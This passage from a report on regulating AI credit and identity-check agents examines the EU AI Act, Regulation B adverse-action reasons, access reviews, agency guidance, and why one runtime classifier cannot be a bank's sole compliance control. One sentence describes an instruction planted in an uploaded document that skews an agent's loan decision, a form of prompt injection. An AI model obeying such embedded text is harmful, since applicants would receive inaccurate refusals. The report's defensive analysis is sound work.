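| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Limits on the damage from a wrong or manipulated output | Evidence that the output is accurate enough and stays so | Provider |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Storage of its own records for at least six months | Logs from the model and other components | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls |
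| Use of the system (Article 26) | Enforcement of some limits in the provider's instructions | Competent staff, suitable input data, and notice to workers and affected people | Deployer |

The duty to manage risk is the clearest example of one that a runtime check can only partly meet. Suppose a credit agent underrates applicants who have recently moved to the country. The authorization layer has no rule about this until somebody discovers the problem, and a limit on loan amounts would not correct it. The provider has to look for such risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

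Olivier (2026), whose company Cerbos sells authorization software, writes in *Authorization for AI agents*, "We do not satisfy Article 9 for you." He also denies that the product makes a customer compliant with the Act. He nevertheless argues that a risk management process is only a document unless something enforces its decisions when the agent calls a tool. This is persuasive for an agent that can approve loans by itself. However, a bank could instead give the agent no tool for approving loans and have employees act on its assessments. The risk management process would still matter, but the agent would make no loan approval call for the authorization layer to check.

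Olivier is broadly right that these obligations fall on the AI system's provider and not on infrastructure vendors, but a vendor has its own duty if its product becomes part of a high-risk system. Article 25(4) requires the vendor to agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines. A bank could use such an agreement to obtain the layer's error rates and a description of what happens when it fails.

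### What a refused applicant is owed

In the United States, a lender's duties depend mainly on the decision it makes, whether or not it uses AI. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. Before that, the lender handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. With the agents, roughly four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week. The authors work for a consultancy and the lender's records are confidential, so outsiders cannot verify these results.

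The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give an applicant who is refused credit the right to know the specific principal reasons. The lender can state them in its notice or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under Regulation B, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

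The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a 2023 circular that lenders using AI could not choose reasons from a sample form if those reasons did not reflect the actual decision. It withdrew the circular in May 2025. As Guda and colleagues point out, the requirement to give the actual reasons comes from Regulation B, and the amendments that took effect in July 2026 left it in place.

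Blocking an action does not supply these reasons. Suppose a bank's agent proposes a 15,000-dollar loan, and the authorization layer stops it because the agent may approve only 10,000. The layer accurately records that the amount exceeds the agent's authority, but the applicant needs reasons based on her income, debts or credit history. A loan officer has to assess the application. Otherwise, the applicant has neither a loan nor an explanation, and the bank can miss its deadline, normally 30 days after it receives a complete application.

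The case is harder when the agent instead proposes refusing the loan and gives "insufficient income" as the reason. The layer can block a letter that gives no reason, and it can compare the stated income with the application. But it cannot establish that income led the model to propose a refusal. An instruction planted in an uploaded document could have changed the result, and the bank would then send an inaccurate notice without knowing it.

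Guda and colleagues suggest comparing the factors in the case record with those in the lender's policy. If the policy lists only income and missed payments but the record shows that the applicant's postcode contributed, an auditor should investigate. They acknowledge that this misses any manipulation that produces a result consistent with the policy. A lender can avoid much of the problem by using the agent to collect the documents and a fixed formula to make the credit decision, because the formula shows which factors counted.

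The lender also has to be able to retrieve the evidence later. In the original deployment, the tool logs did not identify the applicant's case, so auditors could not connect a refusal with the checks behind it. The team added a case number to every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. A bank that kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum would delete US records too early.

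The paper also proves that its audit procedure identifies exactly the cases that meet five conditions: every step carries the case number, the agent uses only permitted tools, the policy is current, the model receives no unredacted personal data, and an auditor can reconstruct the decision. It calls these cases "compliant". The proof assumes that every action passes through the check and that the check's sources are correct. As the paper says, a compliant case can still contain a wrong decision, so it is not necessarily lawful.

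A runtime check can enforce the wrong policy, as one failure in the deployment shows. The lender's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying it because nobody had yet approved the new policy for the system. Their logs looked normal because they were following the latest approved version. Internal auditors found the mistake, which may have exposed the lender to complaints of unfair treatment. Guda and colleagues now suggest sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval.

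### Access that nobody could justify

Financial firms also have to review who can use their systems. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires the nonbank lenders it covers to review their access controls periodically. Auditors who prepare SOC 2 reports, which many firms commission to reassure customers about their security, ask for evidence of access reviews.

A reviewer typically compares an employee's permissions with the duties of the job, but the agents in Guda and colleagues' study had no job description. They used general service accounts with far more permissions than any single task required, and reviewers found no justification for the excess. The lack of justification was an adverse audit finding even though nobody had shown that an agent misused its access.

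A runtime layer can help with the review by recording which permissions an agent uses. If the agent's account can use 12 tools and the agent has called only four of them in three months, the lender has a reason to remove its access to the other eight. The layer can block calls to those eight in the meantime, though removing the permissions is safer. Somebody must also confirm that the agent needs the four tools it does use, since frequent use doesn't make access appropriate.

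### Guidance and standards

The AI Act, Regulation B and the Safeguards Rule bind the firms they cover. Several other documents address agents more directly but are not binding by themselves.

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorization for every request. It warns against relying on permissions checked only at start-up, and gives the example of a support agent that keeps using cached decisions after someone compromises one of its components.

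The guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. Its examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed them.

The joint guidance recommends that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out many supplier payments and most work with customer records, and make many of these controls unnecessary. But the guidance also gives detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, so the most sensible reading is that firms should start with low-risk work and need strong justification for anything more. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. The joint guidance carries a disclaimer that it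 is general material and not legal advice.

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, has a project on agent identity and authorization. The center shows organizations how to apply existing standards and publishes its methods as voluntary practice guides. Such a guide could help a firm link an agent's credential to the person the agent acts for, but following it would not show that the agent's decisions are lawful.

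ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organization. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) summarises its requirements, which include setting objectives, assessing risks and impacts, and documenting why the organization chose its controls. A runtime layer could be one of those controls. Certification is voluntary unless a contract requires it, and it assesses how the organization manages AI rather than testing each decision. Certification also does not create a legal presumption that a system meets the AI Act. Only harmonised standards that the EU has published for that purpose do so, and the delay in producing them was one reason for the new dates.

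In April 2026, US bank supervisors revised their guidance on the models banks use but excluded generative and agentic AI, describing the technology as new and rapidly changing. Banks therefore have to manage agents under their general risk practices. FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, discusses limits on agents' actions in its 2026 oversight report and says that firms remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI. Guda and colleagues describe these limits as a required consideration, but FINRA's annual reports do not create new rules, and firms are bound by its existing rules on supervision.

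Voluntary guidance can still affect a dispute, because a court may use it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow and advises organizations to keep records they can use to defend how they handle risk. A firm that rejects a recommendation should at least record its reasons.

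### Whether one classifier can be the compliance control

A bank might buy a classifier that checks every action its credit agent proposes and blocks those that appear unlawful. Even if the classifier never made a mistake, it would leave several legal duties unmet, so it could not be the bank's only compliance control.

Some legal duties arise before the agent acts. The provider has to design the system so that a person can understand its limits and stop it. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and examined for bias, and a runtime check that blocks a loan decision cannot correct the data behind it.

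A deployer must also tell people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make decisions about them or help make them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can, in most cases, obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The classifier could hold a refusal until the bank had sent the notice, but someone would still have to write an accurate explanation, answer the applicant's questions and correct the decision if it was wrong.

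Fairness often has to be judged across many decisions. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the agent approves 700 from one group and 520 from the other. Each of the 780 refusals may follow the bank's criteria, in which case checking one application at a time would reveal no problem. The bank has to compare the two groups' approval rates to find the gap of 18 percentage points and investigate whether discrimination caused it.

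The layer's records could supply those totals only if the bank also knew each applicant's group, which is often sensitive information. The July amendment lets firms use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. In the United States, the 2026 changes to Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Guda and colleagues note that state laws may still impose such a test.

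Even a classifier that examines every action an agent proposes will miss people who are excluded before the agent proposes one. In Guda and colleagues' deployment, about one in nine applicants could not use the automated process because it required both a working phone number and a working email address. The lender considered another route for them but rejected it because of security and cost. Guda and colleagues found no clear rule on what the lender owed these applicants.

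A real classifier also makes mistakes, and using one to block loans can make refusals difficult to explain. If a bank refuses an application because the classifier flagged it, the classifier's assessment may be one of the factors the bank actually considered. The bank would then have to include it in the reasons it gives the applicant. A language model's risk score would be hard to turn into a specific reason, so a control added for compliance could make it harder to comply with Regulation B.

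Relying on a classifier alone also goes against published guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations not to depend on a single security mechanism. Cuneo and colleagues make a similar recommendation because the software that inspects an agent's actions may miss a violation. They want firms, where feasible, to enforce important prohibitions in a way that does not depend on the agent's interpretation. Nobody has yet tested their proposed framework in practice, but the reasoning behind this recommendation does not depend on the rest of the framework.

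The AI Act requires proportionate controls, not perfect ones. Article 9 allows some remaining risk, Article 14 scales human oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The six agencies likewise recommend matching safeguards to an action's likely impact and reversibility. A classifier with a known miss rate can therefore be a reasonable part of a compliance program. It may be the only runtime check a firm needs for an agent that only tidies an employee's own draft files, if the firm has backed them up.

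The proportionality argument rebuts the objection that a classifier is useless because it sometimes errs. It gives less support to a bank that wants the classifier to be its only compliance control, because proportionality affects how strong a safeguard must be, and a check on actions still doesn't provide a notice or an appeal. For example, a person refused a 500-dollar credit line is entitled to accurate reasons, just like a person refused 50,000 dollars.
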